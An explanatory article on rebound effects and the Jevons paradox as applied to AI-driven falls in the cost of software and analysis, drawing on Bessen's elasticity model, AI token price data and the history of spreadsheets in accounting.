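# Rebound effects when AI cuts the cost of software and analysis

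## What is a rebound effect, and what does the Jevons argument say about software?

A rebound effect is an increase in the use of something after it becomes cheaper to use or produce. People who buy a more fuel-efficient car, for instance, may drive further and lose part of the fuel savings. Sometimes the extra use exceeds the savings, and total consumption rises. Economists call this backfire, or the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865. Since about 2024, programmers and executives have used the idea to predict that as artificial intelligence (AI) cuts the cost of software, contracts, market research and other office work, people will want so much more of these things that the work of producing them will grow.

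### Coal and steam engines

In *The Coal Question*, Jevons argued that, as a rule, using fuel more economically leads to more consumption of it. Britain feared for its coal supply at the time, and he called the common reassurance that better engines and furnaces would make the coal last "wholly a confusion of ideas."

Jevons treated a trade's coal use as the number of works multiplied by the coal each one burns. If blast furnaces need less coal per ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital to the trade. The price of pig iron falls and demand for it grows, until the added furnaces burn more coal than the old ones saved. Where this didn't happen within one trade, he expected that trade's growth to stimulate others and so increase coal use indirectly.

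Jevons drew his evidence from the previous century. In 1769 an average engine could raise about 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot on a bushel of coal, and by 1859 the average Cornish engine could raise about 54 million. Thomas Savery's early engine was so wasteful that hardly anyone could afford to run it. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Scottish ironmakers cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third, yet their total coal consumption rose tenfold, so they must have been making more than thirty times as much iron.

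These figures show that efficiency and consumption rose together. They are weaker evidence that one caused the other, because much else was growing too. By Jevons's own count, the population had doubled since the start of the century while coal use rose eightfold. His paradox concerned coal as an input to industry. He thought households that burned less coal in their grates would mostly save it, an exception that later users of his argument tend to leave out. He also forecast badly, as Greg Rosalsky points out in Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025). Jevons expected the coal to run out and did not foresee that the country would find other sources of energy.

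Jevons treated coal as one case of a wider principle, and his first parallel was labour. He wrote that new machinery throws people out of work "for the moment", but that demand for the cheaper product then widens employment. He gave the example of seamstresses, who earned more once they had sewing machines. Today's argument about AI and jobs comes more from that passage than from the one about coal.

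### How large is a rebound?

Economists returned to the question in the 1970s, when an oil crisis led governments to require more fuel-efficient cars and to ask how much fuel the rules would save. *The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007), a review of more than 500 studies and reports for the UK Energy Research Centre, sets out the usual terms. The direct rebound is extra use of the service that became cheaper, such as more driving in the efficient car. The indirect rebound is the effect on energy use elsewhere, as when the driver spends the saved fuel money on a flight, though writers differ on how much to count as indirect. Together they make up the economy-wide rebound. Researchers express each as a percentage of the saving engineers would predict if nobody changed their behaviour.

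Suppose a mill replaces an engine that burns 100 tons of coal a year with one that does the same work on 50. The expected saving is 50 tons. If the owner runs more machines because power is now cheaper, and the mill burns 70 tons, the extra use offsets 20 of the 50 tons. This is a rebound of 40 percent, and the mill still saves 30 tons. If the owner adds a night shift and the mill burns 120 tons, the extra use is 70 tons. The rebound is then 140 percent, and the mill burns more coal than it did with the old engine.

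The mill does 40 percent more work when it burns 70 tons of coal and 140 percent more when it burns 120. These percentages match the rebounds only because the new engine halves the coal used per unit of work. Since output grows in both cases, its growth alone doesn't prove backfire.

Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015) explain in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* how to estimate the direct effect from the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in quantity bought for each one percent fall in price. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra use offsets half of the saving from a small gain in efficiency. Above 1, extra use exceeds the saving, which is called backfire. A similar threshold helps determine whether cheaper production creates jobs.

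Most measured energy rebounds fall well short of backfire. Sorrell put the direct effect for heating, cooling and car travel in rich countries below 30 percent, and perhaps nearer 10 percent for transport. Economy-wide estimates are higher but less certain. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* that the rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings. Gillingham and colleagues found little support for backfire, though they thought the effects on innovation and productivity growth were poorly understood.

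According to Sorrell, backfire seems most likely when a technology has uses across the whole economy, is used by producers and is at an early stage of its spread. The steam engine and the electric motor meet these conditions, but loft insulation does not. AI programming tools look much more like the steam engine in these respects, which is a reason to take the optimists seriously. But Sorrell also expected rebounds to shrink as demand nears satiation, since a house needs only so much heat. We can't judge from the steam engine whether demand for software is anywhere near that point.

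### From an idea to a release

Programmers write software as source code, text that a computer converts into instructions. They save their changes as commits, each a snapshot of the code with a note describing what changed. When a set of commits completes a repair or new feature, the programmer opens a pull request to have the rest of the team accept the changes into the shared version. Automated tests usually run at this point. A colleague reviews the changes, may ask for corrections, and accepts or rejects them. The team periodically bundles accepted changes into a release, the version that users receive, and then has to keep that release working.

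Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, stresses that producing software has always involved far more than writing code. Teams also gather requirements, design a structure, check quality and control later changes. A coding agent is an AI system that takes on several of these steps in a row. It reads the existing code, plans changes, edits files, runs the tests, looks at the results and tries again, while a person sets the goal and the limits and judges the result. Each round costs money because the underlying AI model uses computing power whenever it runs. Schieferdecker cites a study of one such system in which repeated code review used 59.4 percent of the tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

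### Output, spending and human work

Popular versions of the Jevons argument conflate three quantities: how much software or analysis people produce, how much they spend on it, and how much human work it takes. Suppose a company commissions ten internal tools a year, each taking 100 hours of human work at $100 an hour. A coding agent then cuts the human work to 20 hours per tool and adds $1,000 in computing fees, so the cost per tool falls from $10,000 to $3,000. Whether the company's total spending and human work rise or fall depends on how many tools it now wants.

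| Case | Tools built | Spending | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 10 | $100,000 | 1,000 |
| Modest response | 30 | $90,000 | 600 |
| Strong response | 40 | $120,000 | 800 |
| Very strong response | 60 | $180,000 | 1,200 |

At 40 tools, output has quadrupled and spending has risen by a fifth, but human work has fallen by a fifth. The rebound is about 129 percent in dollars, which is backfire, and 75 percent in hours. Human work exceeds its old level only beyond 50 tools. Hours could also rise while spending fell, if pay per hour dropped far enough.

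Farming is a more extreme example of a modest demand response. Rosalsky reports that the share of American workers in agriculture fell from about 40 percent around 1900 to less than 2 percent now, even though farms produce far more food, because people did not eat enough extra to keep the farmers busy.

The Jevons argument can also be applied to the use of AI itself, as Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, did when he popularized the paradox. In January 2025, technology shares fell after the Chinese company DeepSeek built a strong chatbot at a fraction of its rivals' cost. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" Nadella wrote, predicting that use of AI would soar. His prediction was about sales of computing, and it could come true whether employment of programmers rises or falls.

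### The optimistic argument

In *Jevons paradox* (July 2024), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison applied the idea to software. He suggested, as "one possibility", that AI lowers the price of writing code, many more people then want custom software, and hiring engineers becomes easier to justify because each can deliver more value. In another post the same day, he argued that YouTube and TikTok had multiplied the kinds of film people make without putting professional film crews out of business. He added that demand for custom software had exceeded supply almost since computers began.

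Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, made the fullest version of the argument in December 2025. *Jevons Paradox for Knowledge Work* (Levie, 2025) starts with the history of computing. Mainframes numbered in the hundreds, minicomputers in the tens of thousands and early personal computers in the millions. Accounting software that only the largest companies could afford in the 1970s was used in barbershops by the 2000s. Levie argues that these technologies automated work that follows fixed rules, and that AI agents now lower the cost of work that does not, such as reviewing a contract or designing an advertising campaign.

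Levie's central claim is that AI improves return on investment mainly by reducing the investment, though people who ask what AI is worth tend to look for a bigger return. His example is a ten-person services firm with no software of its own. Building, maintaining and securing an app would once have taken several people, so the firm never started. Now one employee can build a prototype and find out within days whether it is useful. Levie expects such projects to increase demand tenfold or a hundredfold in many areas of work.

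Economists would call this latent demand, meaning uses that people would pay for at a lower price but not at the present one. *The Efficiency Paradox* (Osmani, 2025), a response to Levie, gives the example of a dashboard that would make one team 10 percent more efficient but would take a week to build. Most companies probably have a list of such projects, but neither Osmani nor Levie tries to measure how long the lists are or how much their items are worth.

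On jobs, Levie argues that a person still has to manage the agents, give them context and fit their output into a larger piece of work, and that people will expect more as agents improve. His evidence is American marketing, which grew from a few hundred thousand jobs in the 1970s to the low millions today while technology made each task far quicker. He says these figures are a rough estimate from an AI. The country's population and economy also grew over those fifty years. The example shows that productivity and employment can rise together in a trade, but it isn't enough to support his prediction that they will.

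Willison has since raised a doubt about some of the people who make this case. In May 2026 GitLab, which sells a platform for storing and reviewing code, announced job cuts and in the same statement predicted more software and more builders than ever. Willison wrote that he shared the hope, but noted that GitLab's share price had halved in a year and that a company whose income depends on a growing number of programmers has a strong incentive to believe the number will grow. Levie also sells software to businesses, so he may have a similar incentive.

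*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper about using AI to evaluate work, gives a more guarded version of the hypothesis, in which consumption rises only if costs fall far enough, latent demand is substantial, and complementary costs such as integration and review do not cancel the saving. If they do cancel it, routine work may become abundant while difficult or high-stakes work stays scarce. For software, the pull request and its review therefore matter at least as much as the price of writing code.

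### More software without more developers

Stephan Schmidt, who coaches technology executives, accepts that cheaper code means more software but denies that it means more developers. In *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, Schmidt (2026) argues that every new steam engine in the coal economy needed people to tend it, so coal use, output and employment rose together, and that AI breaks this link between output and employment. He thinks many companies lack good ideas more than they lack programmers. He also thinks efficiency is growing faster than demand, and mentions a freelancer who runs six projects at once. He expects much of the new software to come from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers who never employed a developer and never will. Schmidt himself has built a newsletter tool and a small system for managing his coaching clients, both just for his own use.

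The claim about efficiency and demand would settle the matter, but a single freelancer is weak evidence for it. The restaurant owner is a better argument. Owners who build their own tools spend hours on them, but nobody counts them as developers, so the human work behind software could grow while the profession shrinks. In *Jevons Inversion*, David Jayatillake makes the related objection that the paradox, as people usually apply it, assumes that the same people do the work.

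### If AI does the new work too

A more radical reply starts from the claim by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI is a "general labor substitute for humans". He made it in a January 2026 essay, as reported by Fortune (2026). Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to neighbouring ones. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* summarises why that may fail with AI, which affects all the neighbouring occupations at once and can also do the kinds of new jobs that would normally appear. Demand for software might then grow a hundredfold without creating any work for people.

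Some optimists attach a condition to the Jevons argument. In a passage in Arachne Mag's *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence*, David Oks expects growing demand to absorb gains in efficiency "as long as humans are complementary to the production process". Fortune (2026) reported in May that Amodei had cited the Jevons paradox alongside Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. If a person is the slowest part, cheaper code makes that person's time more valuable.

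If each of the company's internal tools takes 20 human hours, it must build 50 a year to keep its people as busy as before. At two hours per tool it must build 500, and at zero no number is enough. Levie's assurance that nothing close to fully autonomous AI existed applied to December 2025. He also claims that people will keep raising their expectations and so keep finding a role for themselves. That claim doesn't depend on the date, but he offers no mechanism that would guarantee it.

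## When does cheaper production create more work for people?

The company with ten internal tools had to want more than 50 before its people worked more hours than they did without the coding agent. Any trade that becomes more productive has a similar threshold. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, found a simple rule for it while trying to explain why jobs in American cotton mills, steelworks and car plants grew for decades during rapid automation and then declined.

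### Bessen's condition

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, starts with an industry that uses labour to make cloth. Call the amount of labour L and the output per unit of labour A. Total output is then

q = A · L

Suppose that competition holds the price of cloth down to the cost of the labour in it. If the wage is w, an hour of work costs w and yields A yards, so the price of a yard is

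p = w / A

Buyers want a quantity D(p) at that price, and the mills make as much as buyers want. So D(p) = A · L, which rearranges to

L = D(p) / A

When better machines raise A, each yard takes less labour, but it also costs less, so people buy more yards. If A rises by one percent and wages don't change, the price falls by about one percent. Sales then rise by ε percent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, while the labour in each yard falls by one percent. Employment changes by roughly ε − 1 percent, so it grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if ε is below 1.

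Suppose productivity doubles, so that each unit takes half the labour and sells at half the price. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, buyers take 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.83, times as much. Half of 2.83 is 1.41, so the industry needs 41 percent more labour. With the same technology but an elasticity of 0.5, buyers take only 1.41 times as much, and the labour needed falls by 29 percent.

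In this model all of the buyers' money ends up as wages, so labour grows if, and only if, spending grows. The threshold is therefore a demand elasticity of 1, the same value that separates a partial energy rebound from backfire. Bessen also concludes that faster progress does not in itself destroy more jobs, because the elasticity determines whether employment rises or falls and the pace of progress affects only how quickly that happens.

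### Why demand stops responding

A product's elasticity of demand can change. Bessen explains why it declines with an idea from Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1844 about the demand for stone. When stone gets cheaper, people who already build with it gain, and others start using it in place of brick or wood, or to pave roads. Every product has possible uses like these, each worth a different amount to somebody, and people buy it only for the uses worth more than the price.

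If F(p) is the share of uses worth less than the price p, demand is 1 − F(p). Its elasticity is p · f(p) / (1 − F(p)), where f(p) measures how many uses are worth about p. A few new uses increase demand by a larger proportion when the price is high and buyers serve very few uses than when it is low and they already serve most of them.

A hypothetical company could build 100 internal tools, with values spread evenly from $0 to $10,000. It builds every tool worth more than it costs to build, and its only cost is labour at $100 an hour.

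| Cost per tool | Tools built | Hours of work | Elasticity at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 20 | 1,600 | 4.0 |
| $5,000 | 50 | 2,500 | 1.0 |
| $2,000 | 80 | 1,600 | 0.25 |
| $1,000 | 90 | 900 | 0.11 |

As the cost per tool falls, hours of work rise until that cost is half the value of the best tool, and then they fall. Bessen proves that the elasticity of demand likewise drops from above 1 to below 1 for several common patterns of value, including the bell curve and the lognormal, a lopsided curve with a long tail of very valuable uses. In these cases, employment rises and then falls as long as the price starts high enough.

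The table also shows a limit to Bessen's point about pace. If a company's costs fall gradually from $8,000 to $1,000, its hours of work grow for years before they decline. A sudden fall of the same size takes it straight from 1,600 hours to 900, with no increase in between. Bessen allows for this, since he expects a rapid fall in costs to bring satiation sooner.

### Cotton, steel and cars

In the early nineteenth century the average American adult had one set of clothes. Cloth was expensive, and families made much of it at home. Over the century, labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more than three times as much labour. By the middle of the twentieth century, Bessen writes, most people had full closets and were using textiles for draperies and upholstery. Machines kept lowering the price, but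 people no longer bought much more cloth in response.

Steel and cars went through the same stages later. Bessen (2017), *Automation and Jobs* and the 2019 chapter all use long series on American consumption, prices and employment. Bessen fitted a lognormal demand curve to each product and estimated its elasticity at the start and end of the period.

| Industry | Innovation that set off growth | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
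|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | Power loom, 1814 | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | Bessemer process, 1856 | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | Ford's assembly line, 1913 | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

A one percent gain in productivity would have raised employment by about 1.1 percent at the early elasticity of demand for cotton, but cut it by nearly one percent at the late elasticity. American makers of broadwoven textiles employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Over the same period, employment in steelworks fell from over 500,000 to 100,000.

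Some economists attribute the later fall in jobs to faster productivity growth, but Bessen finds that textile and steel productivity grew at similar rates while jobs were increasing and while they were disappearing. Another explanation for the rise and fall is that people spend a smaller share of their income on necessities as they grow richer. Bessen accepts that income matters but thinks prices mattered more. Between 1810 and 2011, American income per head rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton rose more than eight hundredfold and the inflation-adjusted price of cloth fell about a thousandfold. Textile employment after 1995 and steel employment after 1982 fell below what Bessen's curves predict, which he attributes to globalisation.

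The curves' close fit to the consumption data is weaker evidence than it seems. They explain at least 98 percent of the variation, but a flexible curve will fit almost any series that climbs steadily and then flattens, and Bessen calls the elasticities very rough. The timing is better evidence. Consumption in each industry took off after a particular invention, and car employment peaked nearly a century after textile employment, so no single event in the wider economy can explain all three. But all three industries grew enormously. A product that few people wanted at any price would not have produced such a curve, and Bessen would not have included it.

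Bessen says there is no guarantee that AI will reach markets like these. He expects demand to be elastic where a technology meets large unmet needs among people who want it for many different purposes. The ten-person firm in Levie's argument, which has never had its own app, fits that description well, but a bank that has been automating its accounts since the 1950s may not.

### When only the coding gets cheaper

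The mills in Bessen's model have one kind of worker, and all of them become more productive together. In a software team, the gain may come in coding alone. Suppose coding is 30 percent of the cost of a piece of software and becomes five times cheaper, while other costs stay the same. A unit that cost 1.00 now costs 0.70 plus a fifth of 0.30, or 0.76.

With an elasticity of 1.5, the quantity of software rises by a factor of 0.76^−1.5, or 1.51. Each unit needs a fifth as much coding labour as before, so total coding labour falls by 70 percent, while other labour rises by 51 percent. If everyone earns the same wage, total labour rises by 15 percent, because the increase applies to the larger part of the work. With an elasticity of 0.5, total labour would fall by 13 percent.

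So AI can create work for software teams overall even as demand collapses for people who mainly write code. For coding hours to hold steady, the team would have to produce five times as much software in response to a 24 percent fall in price. That requires a demand elasticity of about 5.9, close to Bessen's estimate for cars in 1910.

The arithmetic assumes that every unit of software needs the same mixture of coding and other work, but teams can vary the mixture to some extent. For example, they might build three rough versions and let users choose instead of holding long meetings about requirements. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when inputs must be used in fixed proportions and higher the more easily one can replace another. For a small gain in coding productivity, coding hours grow only if 0.3 times the elasticity of demand plus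 0.7 times the elasticity of substitution is more than 1. With a demand elasticity of 1.5 and a substitution elasticity of 0.5, the sum is 0.8, so coding hours still fall, though by less than with fixed proportions.

Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, found a similar shift in the threshold in Bitcoin mining. Miners burn electricity on calculations that have no other use, and some cryptographers have proposed that they do calculations that customers want instead, with the mining reward acting as a subsidy. If electricity is the only cost and the reward is small, the change raises total electricity use whenever demand for the useful calculations has an elasticity above about 1. If electricity makes up 80 percent of the cost of mining but only 40 percent of the cost of the useful work, the threshold rises to about 2.

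### Where the rule breaks down

Bessen's formula, like the Jevons argument, fails if machines do the whole job. In 2019 he thought this was a remote worry. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, he found only one, the elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Others disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because a different technology replaced it, as with telegraph operators. Bessen limited his analysis to the next ten or twenty years, partly because AI might later replace people in many more occupations. He also relied on the fact that AI at the time did badly at many ordinary human tasks, a premise that is now more outdated than the rest of his argument.

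*Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?* (2025) describes how buyers who once needed a person alongside AI could gradually come to treat the two as alternatives. In its model, more computing power makes AI more capable and cheaper, and the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour rises over time. The paper shows that this shift is possible in theory, but does not measure whether it is happening.

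The second weak point is the assumption that prices follow costs. Suppose productivity doubles but sellers keep half of the gain, so the price falls by a quarter instead of half. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 54 percent and employment falls by 23 percent. The elasticity would have to be 2.4 to keep everyone in work. The company that paid for computing as well as labour had a milder version of this problem. Its hours per tool fell by 80 percent but its cost per tool fell by only 70 percent, so it needed an elasticity of about 1.34 to reach its break-even point of 50 tools.

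On OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer, competition pushes prices down mostly through new models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that sellers changed the list price of an existing model in only 3.5 percent of weeks. The price of a given level of capability still fell by 71 percent a year, because new models offered more capability for the money.

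Wages and other input prices can also rise. Bessen assumes a constant wage, but an industry that needs more people with a rare skill will have to pay them more. If productivity doubles and the wage rises by a third, the price falls only by a third. With an elasticity of 1.5, the industry then needs 8 percent less labour, although its total wage bill grows by 22 percent. The benefit goes to people who already have the skill. For AI-written software, the scarce input might be experienced reviewers or the chips that run the models. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that rents for graphics processors, the chips most AI runs on, rose 48 percent over the past year at specialist cloud companies. Token prices fell over the same period, and Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, noted that investors had been treating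 both as measures of AI demand. Tunguz attributes the fall in token prices to model makers getting more tokens out of each chip, for example by shrinking models and reusing past answers. If those gains run out before the chip shortage ends, the price of AI work will stop falling.

Some demand exists only because rivals also buy. Dupuit's ranking gives each use a value that doesn't depend on what other people do, which works well for clothes but less well for advertising or sales emails. If one firm doubles its advertising, it may gain customers, but if its competitors double theirs too, every firm may end up with the customers it started with. Each firm still has a reason to spend, so the result can be a great deal of extra work with very little extra value. An estimate based on one firm's gain would then badly overstate the gain to the whole industry.

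AI companies are in a race like this. According to Zhang and colleagues, a leading model loses half its share of revenue on OpenRouter within about twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from other firms take four fifths of the lost share, so a developer that stops improving loses its position. This sort of demand can employ many people for as long as the race lasts, but we can learn little from it about how many worthwhile uses remain.

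### Why growth in use is not an elasticity

An industry needs more labour if its output grows faster than its productivity, because labour (L) is output divided by productivity (A). But this growth doesn't show that lower prices caused people to buy more, and the same is true of the growth in coal use that Jevons described. An elasticity compares how much people buy at two prices when nothing else has changed, so it can't be estimated from output growth alone.

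American consumption of cotton cloth would have grown during the century even if prices had not changed, because the population grew more than tenfold and incomes rose. Dividing the growth in consumption by the growth in productivity, using logarithms so that repeated percentage gains add up, gives an apparent elasticity of about 1.35. That ratio doesn't adjust for population or income, so Bessen estimated demand per head and allowed for income.

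Suppose a software firm's productivity doubles, its price halves and its unit sales triple, so it employs 50% more people. The apparent price elasticity of demand is about 1.6. But if unit sales would have grown by 50% anyway, because a new kind of customer had appeared, the lower price only doubled them, and the true elasticity is 1. If unit sales would have doubled anyway, the true elasticity is about 0.6, and cheaper production on its own would have cut jobs.

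Commentators on AI often make this mistake. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, writes that a one percent fall in price "drives" 4.3 percent more tokens among customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, and 6.8 percent more on OpenRouter. He gets these figures by comparing growth in use with the fall in price over the same period. But in that period models also improved, programmers took up coding agents that use far more tokens than chatbots, and many companies bought AI for the first time. The result also depends heavily on the price estimate. The 4.3 matches a price fall of 43 percent, but the growth he quotes for Ramp, 11.1-fold in tokens and 4.7-fold in spending, implies a fall of 58 percent, which would give 2.8 instead.

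The average price can also fall if buyers switch to cheaper models, even when no seller cuts prices, as Tunguz acknowledges. He adds that card data miss large contracts, and that text a model has already processed can cost up to 90 percent less to send again.

Zhang and colleagues' figures show that the apparent elasticity of demand depends heavily on which price is used. Weekly use of OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, almost fourteen-thousandfold. The apparent elasticity is about 2.9 if this growth is compared with the fall in the price of a given level of capability, and about 19 if it is compared with the fall in the average price buyers paid, which was only 17 percent a year. We can't infer from either number what would happen if someone cut prices tomorrow.

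Such ratios also change quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that a measure of OpenRouter's price elasticity dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.2 in the fourth. In the latest four weeks, token use grew by 39 percent while spending did not grow. Satiation might explain some of the drop, but cotton demand took more than a century to go from elastic to inelastic. It seems more likely that the earlier figure included a burst of new users and new products that lower prices did not cause.

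### What researchers have measured

To isolate the effect of price, researchers look for markets where the price changes and little else does, such as cloud computing, where firms rent computers by the hour. Hull and Sattath collected estimates from this market to guess at the demand for large calculations. A study of Amazon's early cloud service, using 2013 data, put the elasticity at 1.2. Later work found averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of rented machines, with only one category of large customers slightly above 1, and another recent study found about 0.5. These studies used different methods and different customers, so the lower later estimates are not good evidence of a trend, although Bessen's account would lead us to expect a decline as a market matures.

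The most careful attempt for AI models is *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025). Better models cost more and also attract more use, which hides the effect of price. The team therefore studied only open models, which anyone may download and run, so several companies sell access to the same model at different prices. The estimated elasticity was only 0.55 when they ignored differences in quality between models, but 1.11 when they compared sellers of the same model on the same day and allowed for lasting differences between those sellers.

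That figure is slightly above the threshold, yet Demirer and colleagues take it as evidence against a Jevons effect, at least in the short run. Much of the measured response comes from customers switching to a cheaper seller of the same thing, which adds nothing to total use, so the elasticity for the whole market must be smaller. Some of the switching is automatic, because OpenRouter's software can send requests to cheaper sellers. But firms take time to decide what to do with AI, and the team leaves open the possibility that years of falling prices have a much larger effect than daily price changes.

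A discount in 2026 showed the same pattern on a larger scale. OpenAI cut the prices of two models, Terra and Luna, from July 27 to August 14 and left a third, Sol, at its list price. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, compared with 1.1-fold for Sol. Most of the share that OpenAI gained came from other companies' models, so Luna's growth alone overstates how much the discount increased total demand.

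Other estimates are near or below 1. The blogger whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, got almost exactly 1 and found that price explains only 18 percent of the variation in a given model's use. According to *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, overall demand is inelastic, although some very cheap and fast models have led people to use AI for many more tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared models of similar capability and found an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model. They could not find a clean price experiment, and they warn that hidden advantages of expensive models would make the estimate too low. Sellers' behaviour also suggests that it is too low, since a company facing an elasticity below 1 could earn more by raising its price.

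All of these estimates for AI come from OpenRouter, whose customers are mostly application developers who can switch models by changing a line of code. The estimates exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who pay a monthly subscription, for whom an extra question costs nothing until they reach a limit.

Software itself is much harder to measure. Companies write a great deal of it for their own use and never price it. A program sold to a million customers costs little more to make than one sold to ten, so we can infer almost nothing about the cost of the labour from the price of a copy. Software also has no natural unit, since a thousand small scripts and one air traffic control system are not amounts of the same thing. Cloud computing and AI tokens are inputs to software, and demand for them depends partly on demand for software, but we can't simply use the elasticity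 for an input as the elasticity for software. If tokens make up only a tenth of the cost of building a feature, halving their price cuts the cost of the feature by just 5 percent. Even if demand for features responded strongly to that cut, token use would rise only modestly, so the elasticity could be low for tokens and high for software.

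## What did spreadsheets do to accounting work?

Accountancy shows how these ideas work out in an office, because the cost of one common task fell suddenly and people have had more than forty years to respond. A spreadsheet was originally a sheet of ledger paper, or several taped together, ruled into rows and columns. An accountant might list a firm's costs and sales down the side and the months across the top, then carry the totals to a larger sheet. Anyone who changed one figure had to recalculate everything that depended on it.

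*A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* (Levy, 1984) describes Don Jackson, a Cincinnati accountant with 40 to 50 clients, mostly small businesses. Before he used electronic spreadsheets, if a client asked how a rise in interest rates from 15 to 18 percent would affect a billing plan, Jackson had to redo the whole sheet. He punched each figure into a calculator, and one of his employees checked it. He told Levy that a job that used to take him 20 hours now took 15 minutes with a spreadsheet.

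Dan Bricklin thought of an electronic spreadsheet in 1978, while he was a student at Harvard Business School. He and the programmer Bob Frankston released VisiCalc for the Apple II computer in October 1979. A user typed a number or a formula into each cell of a grid, and whenever a number changed, the program recalculated every cell that depended on it. Lotus 1-2-3, a more powerful rival for the IBM PC, had sales of $53 million in its first year, according to AB magazine's *Fintech's footprint*. By 1984 a business could start using spreadsheets with a $3,000 computer and a $500 copy of Lotus, and Levy expected Americans to buy more than a million spreadsheet programs that year.

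### Playing "what if"

Jackson's recalculations became eighty times quicker, so he would have had to do eighty times as many to spend as much time on them as before. Levy didn't count how many recalculations people ran, but he found plenty of new uses for spreadsheets. Firms began to check their stock daily and chart the performance of truck drivers. A congressional staff member who used to have barely enough time to add up the defence budget could now see how the total would change if the army ordered fewer tanks. Dick York, a property investor in California whose landlord had no spreadsheet, modelled a lease that combined a monthly rent with a share of his profits. He found a point where agreeing to a higher rent would reduce the total he paid the landlord.

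York's calculation is a good example of latent demand because it was worth doing but too expensive to do by hand. Other new uses are harder to value. Frankston said that people who would once have taken a guess "feel obligated to run the numbers". Mitch Kapor, the head of Lotus, knew of a venture capital firm that assumed applicants had manipulated their spreadsheets and used its own model to correct for this. Some of that work only cancelled out other people's work, as rival advertising does. An insurance executive admitted that he spent far more hours on his models than they were worth. Levy interviewed enthusiasts and people who sold the software, so his essay is better evidence of what people did with spreadsheets than of how much the average firm gained.

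### 400,000 fewer clerks, 600,000 more accountants

*How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*, a Planet Money radio report (Goldstein, 2015), gives the most commonly repeated account of what happened to accounting jobs. In this account, software replaced many bookkeepers and accounting clerks, but the number of accountants grew because clients started asking them "what if" questions. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* gives the figures that usually accompany the story, 400,000 fewer accounting clerks in the United States than in 1980 and 600,000 more accountants, and credits them to Planet Money.

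The figure for clerks is well supported. Using census data, the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson counted 1.62 million bookkeepers and accounting and auditing clerks in 1980 and 1.11 million in 2018, a loss of about 510,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly household survey put the number at 1.25 million in 2025. That would make the loss since 1980 about 370,000, though the survey and the census data aren't strictly comparable.

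Planet Money's figure of 600,000 more accountants since 1980 is plausible but harder to confirm. Census Bureau figures show an increase from 1.49 million to 1.76 million, apparently between 1990 and 2000 and using the same job categories. The household survey found 1.77 million in 2025. If the total was similar when Planet Money made its comparison, a gain of 600,000 implies that there were between 1.1 and 1.2 million accountants in 1980 and that nearly all of the growth came before 2000.

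Since then accountancy has shrunk relative to the rest of the economy. In 2000, one employed American in 74 was an accountant or auditor, based on the Census Bureau's total of 129.7 million people in work. In 2025 it was one in 93. The number of accountants and auditors also varies a lot from year to year. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites a Bloomberg analysis in which it fell by 340,000 in five years, to 1.6 million. The gain since 1980 could therefore be well below or well above 600,000, depending on the year used for comparison.

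Changes in job categories add to the uncertainty. In *Historical CPS employment for 1983-99*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that the categories it adopted in January 2003 created a "complete break in comparability" with earlier ones. Autor and Thompson matched occupations across the change, so their count of clerks is more reliable than a simple comparison of published tables. But matching categories can't correct for employers changing job titles. If an employer starts calling a senior bookkeeper an accountant, one job moves from the shrinking group to the growing one, even if the work stays the same.

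Economic growth matters more than any of this. Total American employment rose 65 percent, from about 99 million in 1980 to 163.5 million in 2025. The number of accountants grew by roughly half, so it barely kept pace with the workforce, if that. If the number of clerks had kept pace, there would have been almost 2.7 million, more than twice the actual number. By the popular figures, the two occupations together grew from about 2.8 million people to 3 million, but their share of all jobs fell by about a third.

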